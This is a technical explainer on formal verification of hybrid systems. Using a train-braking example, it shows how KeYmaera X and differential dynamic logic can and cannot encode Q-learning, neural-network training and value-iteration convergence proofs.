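# Why hybrid-systems verification tools such as KeYmaera X do not easily describe reinforcement learning algorithms

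## What do hybrid-systems tools prove, and what does a reinforcement learning algorithm do?

A hybrid system mixes discrete steps with continuous change. The standard examples are computer-controlled trains, cars, aircraft and robots, in which software makes decisions at intervals and the machine moves according to physics in between. A fault in this software can kill people, and testing cannot cover every situation on a road or railway, so computer scientists have built tools such as KeYmaera X, SpaceEx and Flow* to prove safety mathematically. The user supplies a model that combines a small control program with differential equations, and the tool proves that no behaviour of the model is dangerous.

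Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to earn more reward in future. Engineers want to use it in the same trains, cars and robots. To prove the whole system safe, they could try writing the learning algorithm into the model as one more piece of control software. André Platzer, the computer scientist behind the logic that KeYmaera X uses, writes in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) that this is technically possible, but that the resulting program soon reaches an infeasible size.

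### Hybrid programs

KeYmaera X takes its models as hybrid programs, which are written in a small programming language. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists seven constructs in this language. In the table, α and β stand for any hybrid programs, and x′ is the rate at which x changes.

| Construct | Effect |
|---|---|
| `x := e` | Sets the variable x to the value of the expression e. |
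| `x := *` | Sets x to some real number, any one at all. |
| `?Q` | Carries on if the condition Q is true. Otherwise the run aborts and no longer counts. |
| `x′ = f(x) & Q` | Lets x follow the differential equation for any length of time, zero included, while Q stays true. |
| `α ∪ β` | Runs either α or β. |
| `α; β` | Runs α and then β. |
| `α*` | Repeats α any number of times, zero included. |

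A programmer would find most of this familiar, apart from the differential equation and the nondeterministic choices, which have no probabilities attached. The language does not specify which side of `α ∪ β` runs, how long the differential equation lasts, or how often a loop repeats. Platzer gives two reasons for wanting this nondeterminism. Nobody knows exactly what the car in front will do, and a model that records only "accelerate or brake" may be much easier to reason about, even when the engineers know how their own controller decides. Modellers can still write ordinary branching by using tests, as in `(?Q; α) ∪ (?¬Q; β)`, which means "if Q then α, else β" because only one of the two tests can succeed in any state.

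Probabilities would be a poor substitute here, at least for safety. *Safe AI for CPS* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) gives the example of a disturbance that strikes a car with probability 5%. It may still strike during a long drive, so a safety argument must account for it.

The formal meaning of a hybrid program is a set of pairs of states. A state assigns a real number to every variable, and a pair (s₁, s₂) is in the set when some run of the program leads from s₁ to s₂. For example, the program `a := −4 ∪ a := 2` pairs each start state with two end states that differ only in the value of a. A test `?Q` pairs each state where Q is true with itself and has no pairs for other states, so failed runs are excluded. The set for `α ∪ β` is the union of the sets for α and β. The set for `α; β` contains (s₁, s₃) when some state s₂ makes (s₁, s₂) a pair for α and (s₂, s₃) a pair for β. The set for `α*`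 links zero or more pairs for α in the same way. These sets specify which end states a program can reach from each start state, but not how likely each run is.

### What a safety proof establishes

Differential dynamic logic, or dL, is the logic in which KeYmaera X users state and prove claims about hybrid programs. It extends ordinary logic over the real numbers with two operators. The formula `[α]P` is true in a state if P holds after every run of α from that state, and `⟨α⟩P` is true if P holds after at least one run. A safety claim typically has the form

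```
Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)*] Safe
```

Here Ctrl is the control program and Plant is the physical part of the model, given by differential equations. The formula means that if Init holds at the start, then Safe holds after any number of cycles in which the controller acts and the physical system then evolves. Because the loop can stop after any number of cycles and the differential equations can stop at any instant, Safe must hold at every moment, not just at the end of a full cycle. This pattern is still commonly used. For example, *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) applies it to a vehicle that follows waypoints under the driving software Autoware.

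If every run of a controller fails some test, `[α]P` is true because there are no counterexamples, so a controller that cannot act counts as safe. Feng and colleagues therefore also require a proof of `⟨Ctrl⟩ true`, which means that at least one action is always available.

### A train that must stop in time

The running example of Feng and colleagues, which comes from earlier work on train control, fits in four lines:

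```
Init   ≡  A > 0 ∧ B > 0 ∧ T > 0 ∧ x + v²/(2B) ≤ e
Ctrl   ≡  (a := −B) ∪ (?(x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e); a := A)
Plant  ≡  t := 0; {x′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T ∧ v ≥ 0}
Safe   ≡  x ≤ e
```

The train is at position x with speed v, and the network's scheduler has assigned it a point e that it must not pass. In each cycle the controller either brakes at rate B, which is always allowed, or accelerates at rate A, which is allowed only if a test passes. The clock t ensures that the controller runs again within T seconds, and the condition v ≥ 0 prevents braking from making the train move backwards.

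For example, let A = 2 and B = 4 metres per second squared and T = 1 second, and let the train be at x = 0 with a speed of 10 metres per second. Under full braking, it needs v²/(2B) = 100/8 = 12.5 metres to stop. If it accelerates for one more cycle, it covers 10 + 1 = 11 metres and reaches 12 metres per second, then needs another 144/8 = 18 metres to stop. The model therefore permits acceleration if e is at least 11 + 18 = 29 metres away, and for any e between 12.5 and 29 metres the train must brake. If e is 12 metres away, Init is false and the formula gives no guarantee, which is reasonable because no controller could stop the train in time.

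A proof has to cover infinitely many runs, and unrolling the loop round by round would never finish. The standard way out is a loop invariant, a condition Inv for which one can show that

1. Init implies Inv,
2. if Inv holds before one round of `Ctrl; Plant`, it holds afterwards,
3. Inv implies Safe.

Init itself works as the invariant. Its main condition is that the stopping point, x + v²/(2B), is no further than e. Step 1 is then immediate, and step 3 follows because v²/(2B) is never negative. The more obvious candidate, x ≤ e, fails at step 2. A train one metre short of e and travelling at 10 metres per second satisfies x ≤ e, but a second later it is seven metres past e, even with the brakes fully on.

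Step 2 takes a little algebra for each choice, braking or accelerating. If the train brakes, its position after t seconds is x + vt − Bt²/2 and its speed is v − Bt. When we substitute these into the expression for the stopping point, every term containing t cancels, leaving x + v²/(2B), so braking does not move the stopping point. If the train accelerates, the stopping point after t seconds is x + vt + At²/2 + (v + At)²/(2B), which grows with t and is therefore largest at t = T. The test compared this largest value with e before allowing acceleration.

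With e = 29, the train accelerates for one second and reaches 11 metres, moving at 12 metres per second. It could accelerate again only if e were at least 48.5, so it has to brake. After one, two and three seconds of braking, it is at 21, 27 and 29 metres, with speeds of 8, 4 and 0 metres per second. Its stopping point stays at 29 metres while it brakes.

KeYmaera X mechanises this argument with axioms that break programs into parts. They reduce a claim about `α ∪ β` to a claim about α and a claim about β, and a claim about a simple differential equation to a claim about its solution at all times t ≥ 0. In a case like this one, the result is a formula about real numbers and polynomials, which a procedure called quantifier elimination can decide. The proof holds for all positive A, B and T, every starting position that satisfies Init, any number of control cycles, and every way of choosing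 between the two options, so a driver who tosses a coin whenever the test permits acceleration is as safe as one who always brakes.

### Provers and reachability tools

KeYmaera X is an interactive prover that lets the user supply the invariant, guide individual proof steps, or ask for a fully automatic attempt. In the theorem-proving category of an annual comparison of verification software, it proved 50 of 61 small examples without help and 60 with scripts (Mitsch, Jin and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, 2026). Of eight larger case studies on trains, aircraft and robots, it proved five without help and all eight with scripts. Language models may take over some of the scripting, which is the aim of *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026).

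SpaceEx and Flow* instead perform reachability analysis, which automatically computes a set containing every state the system can reach. SpaceEx does this for systems whose equations are linear in each mode of operation, and Flow* also accepts nonlinear polynomial equations. The user gives Flow* a model, an unsafe set, a time limit and a maximum number of discrete jumps, and the tool checks whether its computed set touches the unsafe one (Chen, Ábrahám and Sankaranarayanan, 2013). If it doesn't, the system is safe up to those limits. If it does, the system may be unsafe, or the computed set may just be larger than necessary. According to the companion report on nonlinear systems, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2026), KeYmaera X needs no time limit and no bound on the starting states. In the report's chemical-reaction benchmark, the task is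 to bound the sum of three concentrations whose rates of change cancel exactly. KeYmaera X handled all three parameter settings with a single symbolic proof in 0.2 seconds, while the reachability tools, which followed the reaction step by step, took between 25 seconds and nearly two hours for each setting. Few benchmarks have such a convenient conservation law, though.

### Three assumptions

All of these proofs concern a model, which has to be built first. In *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, a paper for a 2019 workshop, Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020) name three assumptions that people usually make when applying KeYmaera X, SpaceEx or Flow*, and argue that each fails in real autonomous vehicles.

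Users of these tools assume a symbolic description of the world, in which the variables x, v and e have values, at least within some margin of error. A train may well receive e from a scheduler. But in the paper's example of a car approaching a stop sign, the car's software must work out the sign's position from camera images, and a proof about x and e does not cover that step.

They also assume that a model of how every agent decides is available at design time. The model has to include what the controlled vehicle might do in each state and what everyone else on the road might do. It may be nondeterministic, but it must be complete, because the proof does not cover actions missing from the model.

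They also assume physics accurate enough to predict how each action affects the quantities that matter for safety. In the train model, full braking yields exactly B. On wet rails it may yield less, and the 12.5-metre figure is then wrong even if the proof is correct. Platzer jokingly makes the same point by noting that renaming a verified bouncing-ball model `car.kyx` and proving it again doesn't make any car safer.

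These assumptions reflect how the tools are ordinarily used, and only partly the logic underneath. The second matters most for a learning controller, because nobody knows its decisions at design time. The train proof shows one way to loosen that assumption, since the proof covers any controller that stays within the two options, including one that nobody has written yet. But the proof cannot describe how such a controller comes to choose one option over the other, and describing that requires the learner's own mathematics.

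### Learning from reward

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning problem as a Markov decision process. This has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each possible next state given the present state and action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule for picking the action in each state, and it may involve chance. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, where a reward k steps in the future is multiplied by γᵏ. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the total.

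To treat the train this way, one could divide position and speed into small ranges and let each combination be a state. The actions would be "brake" and "accelerate". Probabilities would account for conditions such as wet rails, and the reward could reflect punctuality, energy use and passenger comfort. An engineer who knew all the probabilities and rewards could compute the best policy without learning. In reinforcement learning, as *A Tutorial Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains, these quantities are fixed but unknown to the learner, which must learn about them by experiment.

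That makes exploration necessary, because a program that always takes the action with the best record so far may never try a better one. The simplest remedy is the ε-greedy rule, which *Reinforcement Learning via Reasoning from Demonstration* (2020) describes. The program usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, but with probability ε it takes a random one. For a train with two actions and ε = 0.1, the random draw falls on the less favoured action half the time, so about one decision in twenty goes against the program's estimates. Some of those decisions will be to accelerate where the estimates favour braking. Another method, used in *Feature Reinforcement Learning In Practice* (2011), is to start with estimates that are far too high, so that the program favours untried actions until experience corrects the estimates.

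Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in a doctoral thesis of 1989, is among the simplest algorithms of this kind. It keeps a table with one number Q(s, a) for each state s and action a, an estimate of the total discounted reward that follows if the program takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. After each step the program has seen a reward r and a new state s′, and it corrects a single entry:

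```
Q(s, a)  ←  Q(s, a) + η · ( r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )
```

The maximum runs over all actions a′ in the new state, and the step size η, between 0 and 1, controls how far the entry moves. (Most authors write α for the step size, but here α already stands for a hybrid program.) Suppose the old value is 0, the step size is 0.5, the reward is 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the best entry for the new state is 2. The target is then 1 + 0.9 · 2 = 2.8. The entry moves half of the way from 0 to 2.8, so its new value is 1.4. Repeating the same step would raise it to 2.1 and then 2.45, approaching 2.8. In a real run the target also changes, because the program updates the entries for s′ too.

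Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved in *Q-Learning* that the table converges to the optimal values with probability 1 if the program keeps trying every action in every state, stores the values as separate entries, and uses step sizes that meet certain conditions. In practice, many people use a small constant step size and find the estimates good enough. When there are too many states for a table, a neural network can replace it, and training then changes the network's weights.

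### The algorithm, the policy and the train

In discussions of "safe reinforcement learning", it is easy to confuse the learning algorithm, the policy and the physical system. The learning algorithm is the update rule and the exploration method. It is short and fixed, and the code is much the same whether the task is driving a train or playing a board game. The policy is what the algorithm has learned by a given moment. For the train, it is a large table where the software looks up whether to brake or accelerate. The physical system is the train, with its mass, brakes and track, and its physics are the same whatever the table contains.

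Claims about the algorithm, the policy and the train are separate, and none implies another. The convergence theorem of Watkins and Dayan is about the algorithm. "At 10 metres per second, the software never accelerates with less than 29 metres to go" is about a policy. "Full braking yields 4 metres per second squared" is about the train. An algorithm can converge and still produce a policy that overruns e, if the reward for punctuality outweighs the penalty for an occasional overrun. A policy that keeps its distance may come from an algorithm about which nobody has proved anything. If the brakes are too weak, the train can overrun e even when the algorithm converges and the policy keeps its distance.

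Q-learning estimates the values of the best policy regardless of which actions the program takes during training, so a train that is still learning may behave quite unlike the policy that its table recommends. A Markov decision process also differs from the plant of a hybrid program, although both describe "the environment". The plant follows differential equations in continuous time and has no rewards, while the decision process advances in steps and includes rewards and probabilities.

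The point at which learning stops determines how much of the learner a safety model must include. If an engineer trains the program in simulation, freezes the table and installs it, the learning algorithm plays no further part, and the train runs an ordinary, if unusually large, control program. If learning continues in service, every control cycle both reads the table and rewrites an entry, so the table is part of the system's state, just as position and speed are.

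## What does Q-learning look like when it is written as a hybrid program?

For a train that keeps learning in service, the model must include both the table and the update rule. The smallest useful example has two position cells and two actions, braking and accelerating. Positions before a point m on the track form cell 1, and positions from m onwards form cell 2. Hybrid programs have no tables, so each of the table's four entries becomes a separate variable. The variables q1b and q1a hold the values of braking and accelerating in cell 1, and q2b and q2a hold the corresponding values for cell 2.

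### The program

```
Look     ≡  p := x; ((?(x < m); c := 1) ∪ (?(x ≥ m); c := 2))

Choose   ≡  (u := 0; a := −B) ∪ (u := 1; a := A)

Plant    ≡  t := 0; {x′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T ∧ v ≥ 0}

Reward   ≡  (?(x ≤ e); r := x − p) ∪ (?(x > e); r := −100)

Best     ≡  (?(x < m ∧ q1b ≥ q1a); w := q1b)
          ∪ (?(x < m ∧ q1b < q1a); w := q1a)
          ∪ (?(x ≥ m ∧ q2b ≥ q2a); w := q2b)
          ∪ (?(x ≥ m ∧ q2b < q2a); w := q2a)

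Write    ≡  (?(c = 1 ∧ u = 0); q1b := q1b + η·(r + γ·w − q1b))
          ∪ (?(c = 1 ∧ u = 1); q1a := q1a + η·(r + γ·w − q1a))
          ∪ (?(c = 2 ∧ u = 0); q2b := q2b + η·(r + γ·w − q2b))
          ∪ (?(c = 2 ∧ u = 1); q2a := q2a + η·(r + γ·w − q2a))

Learner  ≡  (Look; Choose; Plant; Reward; Best; Write)*
```

`Look` stores the current position in p and the cell number in c. `Choose` picks an action and records it in u, with 0 for braking and 1 for accelerating. `Plant` is the same physics as before. `Reward` gives one point per metre travelled, or −100 if the train is past e. `Best` stores the larger entry for the new cell in w, and this value is the term max Q(s′, a′) in the update rule. `Write` corrects the entry for the old cell and the chosen action.

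Take the earlier numbers, with A = 2, B = 4, T = 1 and e = 29, and let m = 10, η = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. All four entries start at 0. Here is one possible run of three full cycles:

| Start of cycle | Action | End of cycle | Reward | Entry changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0, v = 10 | accelerate | x = 11, v = 12 | 11 | q1a: 0 to 5.5 |
| x = 11, v = 12 | accelerate | x = 24, v = 14 | 13 | q2a: 0 to 6.5 |
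| x = 24, v = 14 | brake | x = 36, v = 10 | −100 | q2b: 0 to about −47 |

The train overruns e in the third cycle, so this learner is not safe. The mistake was accelerating at 11 metres, but the learner penalised braking because the train was braking when it passed e. The table cannot distinguish situations that differ only in speed, because its cells do not include speed. A usable table would need a cell for each combination of position and speed, and even ten ranges of each make 100 cells.

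### The workarounds

In an ordinary programming language, `Write` would be a single line that updates `Q[c][u]`. The difficulty in a hybrid program is not finding the cell number. If all cells have width d and x is not negative, one line does it for any number of cells:

```
c := 1; (c := c + 1)*; ?((c − 1)·d ≤ x ∧ x < c·d)
```

The loop may stop at any value of c, and the test discards every run in which it stopped at the wrong one. But once c is 57, the language has no way to use c as an index to read the 57th entry. The program needs a separate test and assignment for each possible value of c.

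The maximum also becomes a case split, and omitting ties from it can make the model useless. Suppose a modeller writes `Best` with strict inequalities, q1b > q1a in one branch and q1b < q1a in the other. All entries start at 0, so they tie, and every run that enters the loop fails in the first cycle. That leaves only the run that repeats the loop zero times, so KeYmaera X could prove `[Learner] Safe` even though the train never moves in the model.

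Exploration is harder to imitate. A modeller could try to write the ε-greedy rule by drawing a number z between 0 and 1 and exploring if z is below ε:

```
z := *; ?(0 ≤ z ∧ z ≤ 1);
((?(z < ε); Explore) ∪ (?(z ≥ ε); Greedy))
```

Here `Explore` is the free choice in `Choose`, and `Greedy` takes the action with the larger entry. Since z can be any number in the range, the program can take either branch whenever ε is strictly between 0 and 1. The train can therefore move in the same ways for ε = 0.001 and ε = 0.999, and in both cases there are runs in which the learner never explores. Plain `Choose` allows the same movements, so the program above uses that shorter form.

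This has an odd consequence: the program updates the table in every cycle, but the table has no effect on where the train can go. It matters only if the learner stops exploring and always follows its estimates. `Choose` would then become

```
Greedy  ≡  (?((c = 1 ∧ q1b ≥ q1a) ∨ (c = 2 ∧ q2b ≥ q2a)); u := 0; a := −B)
         ∪ (?((c = 1 ∧ q1a ≥ q1b) ∨ (c = 2 ∧ q2a ≥ q2b)); u := 1; a := A)
```

with both actions allowed in a tie.

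A real controller would update its table once every T seconds, but `Plant` can stop at any moment up to T, so the program also includes learning steps after shorter cycles. Adding the test `?(t = T)` after `Plant` would remove these extra steps. It would also remove every run in which the train brakes to a halt partway through a cycle, because the condition v ≥ 0 stops the differential equation before the clock reaches T. The test `?(t = T ∨ v = 0)` would keep those runs, but the proof would then establish Safe only at the ends of cycles, so for a safety proof it is better to leave the extra learning steps in.

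### What KeYmaera X accepts

Some of these workarounds depend on the version of the tool. According to the KeYmaera X syntax guide, the functions min, max and abs are built in. `Best` therefore shrinks to two branches:

```
Best  ≡  (?(x < m); w := max(q1b, q1a)) ∪ (?(x ≥ m); w := max(q2b, q2a))
```

This makes the program easier to read, but the proof still has to cover two cases, because a statement about max(q1b, q1a) is shorthand for one statement that applies when q1b is larger and another that applies when it isn't.

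The tool also lets users declare function symbols, but KeYmaera X's *Cheat Sheet* states that these cannot change their value while a program runs. A function Q could therefore represent a fixed table, with Q(c, u) as an entry, but not a table that the program updates.

Version 5 of KeYmaera X, released in August 2022, added exp, sin and cos, and a release in June 2023 added tan. The prover's release notes mention no arrays or indexed variables. The newest version on LS-Lab's *Releases* page, 5.1.2 from July 2025, only fixes bugs.

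### Counting variables and paths

With 100 cells and two actions, the table has 200 entries, so the program needs 200 variables. `Write` has 200 branches, one for each entry. If `Best` uses the built-in max, it has 100 branches, one for each cell the train might have reached. Any branch of `Best` can in principle precede any branch of `Write`, so one control cycle has up to 100 × 200 = 20,000 paths, or 40,000 without the built-in max. The two cases in `Reward` could double either figure.

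Many of these paths are physically impossible, because a train cannot cross the whole track in one second and never moves backwards. The program text does not show this, so someone has to derive it from the differential equation and use it to rule the paths out.

The program's text grows more slowly than the number of paths through it. For 100 cells, the text has a few hundred branches, which a short script could generate. The number of paths grows faster because the program reads from one place in the table and writes to another. For N cells and k actions, there are up to kN² paths, so doubling the number of cells quadruples this maximum.

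These numbers are small for a learner. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer used Q-learning to control a simulated car that follows another car. They chose Q-learning because it is simple, and the setting was simple enough for a table. The learner could brake, accelerate or keep its relative speed, and the grid had about 20,000 possible starting states. The paper does not give the table's size, but three actions per state make about 60,000 entries. Written out like the train program, this learner would have a variable for each entry and up to 1.2 billion paths per cycle.

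A modeller can trade some of the branches for arithmetic. Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, writes the Q-learning rule as an update to every entry at once, multiplied by a factor that is 1 for the entry just visited and 0 for all others. In the two-cell program, the polynomial (2 − c)·u is such a factor for q1a. It equals 1 when c = 1 and u = 1, and 0 for the other three combinations. If d is the correction r + γ·w minus the old entry, `Write` turns into four assignments without any tests:

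```
q1b := q1b + η·d·(2 − c)·(1 − u);   q1a := q1a + η·d·(2 − c)·u;
q2b := q2b + η·d·(c − 1)·(1 − u);   q2a := q2a + η·d·(c − 1)·u
```

With 100 cells, though, a polynomial in c that equals 1 at one cell number and 0 at the other 99 must have degree at least 99. Using these polynomials replaces the case split with 200 assignments that have very long formulas.

### A logic with indexed variables

Platzer had already developed a logic that supplies the missing addresses, for a different purpose. On a motorway, cars join and leave, so no fixed list of variables can describe the traffic. Platzer (2012), in *A Complete Axiomatization of Quantified Differential Dynamic Logic for Distributed Hybrid Systems*, therefore replaces the variable x with a term x(i), the position of car i. Programs can assign new values to such terms, either for one car or for all cars at once. In this logic, quantified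 dL, the whole of `Write` fits on one line, however many cells there are:

```
Q(c, u) := Q(c, u) + η·(r + γ·w − Q(c, u))
```

According to Platzer, quantified dL can model all data structures because it can define a complete object-oriented programming language. He also discusses the alternative of giving each car its own variables x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, which fails if the number of cars is unknown. Even with a known number, he argues, this is inefficient because all the reasoning has to be repeated for each car or each pair of cars. The table variables in the train program have the same problem.

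KeYmaera X does not offer quantified dL. Of two older provers, KeYmaeraD was built for this logic and KeYmaera supports part of it, according to Symbolaris' *Logic for Distributed Hybrid Systems*. KeYmaera lets users declare functions that take arguments and whose values a program can change. But the developers have marked KeYmaeraD as outdated, and its project page recommends KeYmaera X for ordinary hybrid systems and the older KeYmaera for distributed ones. A modeller who wants an indexed table therefore has to give up KeYmaera X. Indexing would also shorten only the program. A proof that depends on the table's contents would still need statements about its entries, and a single statement about all of them helps only if they share a useful property.

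### One training step for a small neural network

A neural network computes its estimates directly from position and speed, so it needs no lookup. The simplest method of this kind computes each estimate as a weighted sum of features such as position and speed. In linear temporal-difference learning, which Zhang also describes, each step changes every weight by the product of the step size, the prediction error and that weight's feature. A hybrid program can express this update with one polynomial assignment per weight.

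Now take a network with two inputs, x and v, and two hidden units:

```
h1 = tanh(k1·x + l1·v + b1)        h2 = tanh(k2·x + l2·v + b2)
```

The function tanh is a smooth S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. The network estimates the value of accelerating as f1·h1 + f2·h2 + f0 and the value of braking as g1·h1 + g2·h2 + g0. It has twelve weights in total, three times as many learned numbers as the two-cell table.

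Suppose the train has just accelerated from position p and speed s. The program has stored the values of h1 and h2 at that point, and w again holds the better of the two estimates for the new state. One training step is then

```
d  := r + γ·w − (f1·h1 + f2·h2 + f0);
b1 := b1 + η·d·f1·(1 − h1²);      b2 := b2 + η·d·f2·(1 − h2²);
k1 := k1 + η·d·f1·(1 − h1²)·p;    k2 := k2 + η·d·f2·(1 − h2²)·p;
l1 := l1 + η·d·f1·(1 − h1²)·s;    l2 := l2 + η·d·f2·(1 − h2²)·s;
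f1 := f1 + η·d·h1;                f2 := f2 + η·d·h2;
f0 := f0 + η·d
```

The factor 1 − h1² is the slope of tanh, which determines how strongly a change in b1, k1 or l1 affects the output. Hybrid programs make one assignment at a time, and the lines for b1, k1 and l1 use the old value of f1, so the line for f1 has to come after them.

All of this has been legal in KeYmaera X only since version 5. *Implicit Definitions with Differential Equations for KeYmaera X (System Description)* (Gallicchio, Tan and colleagues, 2022) added a way to define functions as solutions of differential equations. For example, tanh is the solution of y′ = 1 − y² that starts at 0. Previously, users could define only abbreviations for expressions they could already write. To model a pendulum, they had to carry the sine and cosine of its angle in extra variables with their own differential equations, which Gallicchio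 and colleagues call "cumbersome and subtle to get right". The new method covers smooth functions of one variable, which is enough for tanh. Many networks instead use max(0, z), which isn't smooth at 0, but KeYmaera X has max built in.

Gallicchio and colleagues also used tanh to prove a bound on the activity of two interacting neurons. The connection weights in their model are fixed, whereas a training step changes a network's weights. The step above changes nine of the twelve weights, while a table update changes one entry. The next step uses the new weights inside tanh, so the formulas for the resulting weights contain nested tanh terms.

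A network with two hidden layers of 64 units each, still small by current standards, has 4,482 weights. A smooth network avoids the thousands of branches that a table needs, but a network that uses max(0, z) needs branches again, because each of the 128 hidden units can be on either side of the corner at z = 0.

Many practical training methods add more state because they store past steps and train on random samples from them. If each stored step consists of two positions, two speeds, an action and a reward, a memory of 10,000 steps needs another 60,000 variables, and the program again has to look up entries by number.

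### Possible and practical

None of these obstacles makes the encoding impossible. A hybrid program can repeat α while Q is true using `(?Q; α)*; ?¬Q`, and it can count by adding 1 to a variable that starts at 0. By a classical result of computability theory, a few counters with loops and tests for zero can carry out any computation. Random draws can be encoded too, because software usually produces them with a deterministic formula for pseudorandom numbers, which a hybrid program could contain.

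The number of variables need not grow either. A computer stores each table entry with a limited number of digits, so a modeller could join all the entries into one whole number stored in a single variable. With 200 entries of 64 binary digits each, that number would have 12,800 binary digits. Loops like the one that found the cell number could split it into entries and rejoin them. The program would be short and use only a few variables, but it would be almost unreadable, and any proof about a table entry would first have to establish facts about the number's digits.

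Tools like KeYmaera X can describe reinforcement learning, but not easily. The same difficulty arises with ordinary control software. *Heterogeneous Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Ulbrich and colleagues, 2025) notes that engineers who verify a system of software and physics often translate the software into a hybrid program. It calls such translations "neither seamless nor intuitive", because they hide the structure of the original and prevent engineers from using existing verification tools for its language. A translation may also differ from the code that runs, because the variables of a hybrid program are exact real numbers, while an implemented learner rounds its table entries after every update.

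Teuber and colleagues propose keeping each part of a system in its own language and combining the logics. In their example, a Java method controls a car approaching a stop sign. They verify the method with a logic for Java and the car's motion with dL, and join the two results in one proof. The method is short and does not learn, but Java has arrays, so a Q-table could be stored as an array.

Fulton and Platzer did not write their learner as a hybrid program either. They used dL for the car and its permitted actions, and defined the learner in ordinary mathematics as two functions, `choose` and `update`. `choose` returns an action, and `update` returns the next learned state, which may be a table or a neural network. Their safety theorem does not depend on how either function works.

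## Which claims about learning can dL state?

A hybrid program for a learner is of little use without a property to prove about it. For the train, the property was that x never exceeds e. For a reinforcement learning algorithm, *CertRL* (Vajjha, Shinnar and colleagues, 2020) names convergence as the primary correctness property, meaning that the algorithm should arrive, in the limit, at a policy with the highest expected discounted reward. That claim involves a limit, an expected value and a comparison with every other policy. A dL formula, by contrast, can state that every run of a program, or at least one run, ends in a state where some condition holds, which is enough for some algorithms.

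### A convergence proof that works

Value iteration is an older relative of Q-learning for engineers who already know all the probabilities and rewards. It keeps one value per state. In each round it replaces every value by the best available sum of expected reward and discounted value of the next state. Take a train that is either late or on time, with one decision per minute:

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
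|---|---|---|---|
| Late | coast | 0.5 | late |
| Late | accelerate | −0.1 | late or on time, probability 0.5 each |
| On time | hold speed | 1.9 | late or on time, probability 0.5 each |

Let V1 be the value of being late and V2 the value of being on time, with a discount factor of 0.9. One round of value iteration is then a short hybrid program:

```
Round  ≡  new1 := max(0.5 + 0.9·V1, −0.1 + 0.9·(0.5·V1 + 0.5·V2));
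          new2 := 1.9 + 0.9·(0.5·V1 + 0.5·V2);
          V1 := new1;  V2 := new2;
          d := 0.9·d;  n := n + 1
```

The variable n counts rounds. The variable d is an upper limit on the error, used only in the proof, and has no effect on the values. Both values start at 0, and d starts at 10.

The correct values are 8 for late and 10 for on time, the only pair that a round leaves unchanged. Suppose V1 is within d of 8 and V2 is within d of 10. Their average is then within d of 9, and the discount factor shrinks this error to 0.9·d. The value of accelerating is therefore within 0.9·d of 8, and `new2` is within 0.9·d of 10. Coasting cannot spoil this, because its value is at most 0.5 + 0.9·(8 + d) = 7.7 + 0.9·d. So the condition

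```
|V1 − 8| ≤ d  ∧  |V2 − 10| ≤ d
```

is a loop invariant. Since 10 · 0.9⁴⁴ is about 0.097, 44 rounds bring the error below 0.1. The policy is right much sooner. From the second round on, accelerating has the higher value, although both values are still about 7 too low at that point.

dL can even state convergence itself. Platzer's definition of dL allows quantifiers in front of the program operators, so a user can write the textbook definition of a limit:

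```
V1 = 0 ∧ V2 = 0 ∧ d = 10 ∧ n = 0  →
    ∀δ>0 ∃N [Round*] (n ≥ N → |V1 − 8| < δ ∧ |V2 − 10| < δ)
```

For every tolerance δ there is a number N such that both values are within δ of the correct ones from round N onwards. Proving this requires a relation between d and n. The exact relation, d = 10 · 0.9ⁿ, is not a polynomial, but the weaker condition d·(n + 9) ≤ 90 is sufficient. It holds at the start, and each round preserves it because 0.9·(n + 10) is never more than n + 9. Therefore N = 90/δ is always large enough. For a tolerance of 0.1 this gives 900 rounds instead of 44, but any bound on d that shrinks to zero is enough to prove convergence.

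This works because value iteration is deterministic. The probabilities of 0.5 are ordinary numbers in the program, and each round has exactly one outcome. For this reason, Zhang counts proofs about value iteration as dynamic programming (planning with a known model) rather than reinforcement learning.

The formula also contains nothing that identifies the numbers 8 and 10 as the highest expected rewards. That requires a separate theorem, the Bellman optimality principle. A modeller can include expected rewards in the program by storing the probability of being late as a variable and adding up the average reward minute by minute. This is easy for one fixed policy, but a learner's table is random too. With two possible outcomes per step, 20 steps can lead to over a million different tables, each with its own probability.

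### A fixed number of states

So far the formula covers one train with two states. A modeller can generalise it by replacing the numbers with symbols, because a valid dL formula holds for all real values of its symbols. One proof could then cover every reward, every probability and every discount factor below 1. The invariant would also use symbols for the correct values, with the assumption that a round leaves them unchanged.

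The program's text fixes the number of states. Adding a third state requires a variable V3, another assignment, longer sums and a new proof. People want a single theorem that covers every finite decision process. Vajjha and colleagues proved it in Coq, a general-purpose prover in which one can directly write "for every finite set of states".

### When chance becomes free choice

For the late train, Q-learning keeps an entry for coasting, whose correct value is 0.5 + 0.9 · 8 = 7.7, and an entry for accelerating, whose correct value is 8. If a modeller writes exploration as a nondeterministic choice, as in the two-cell program, one legal run coasts every time. In that run, the entry for accelerating stays at its initial value of 0, and the entry for coasting approaches 5, the value of earning 0.5 per minute forever. Both entries end up wrong, and the table ranks the worse action higher. The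 claim "every run converges to the correct values" is therefore false, and no proof technique can establish it.

Assuming that the learner keeps trying every action would exclude such runs, but this isn't enough, because the effect of accelerating has also become a nondeterministic choice. In another legal run, the learner keeps trying both actions, and accelerating makes up the delay only once in every hundred attempts. With suitably shrinking step sizes, the entries then settle near 5 for coasting and 4.4 for accelerating, so the table again recommends coasting. That would be the right recommendation if accelerating really worked that rarely. Every action and every outcome occurs infinitely often in this run, but the frequencies are wrong, and the model no longer contains the information needed to correct them.

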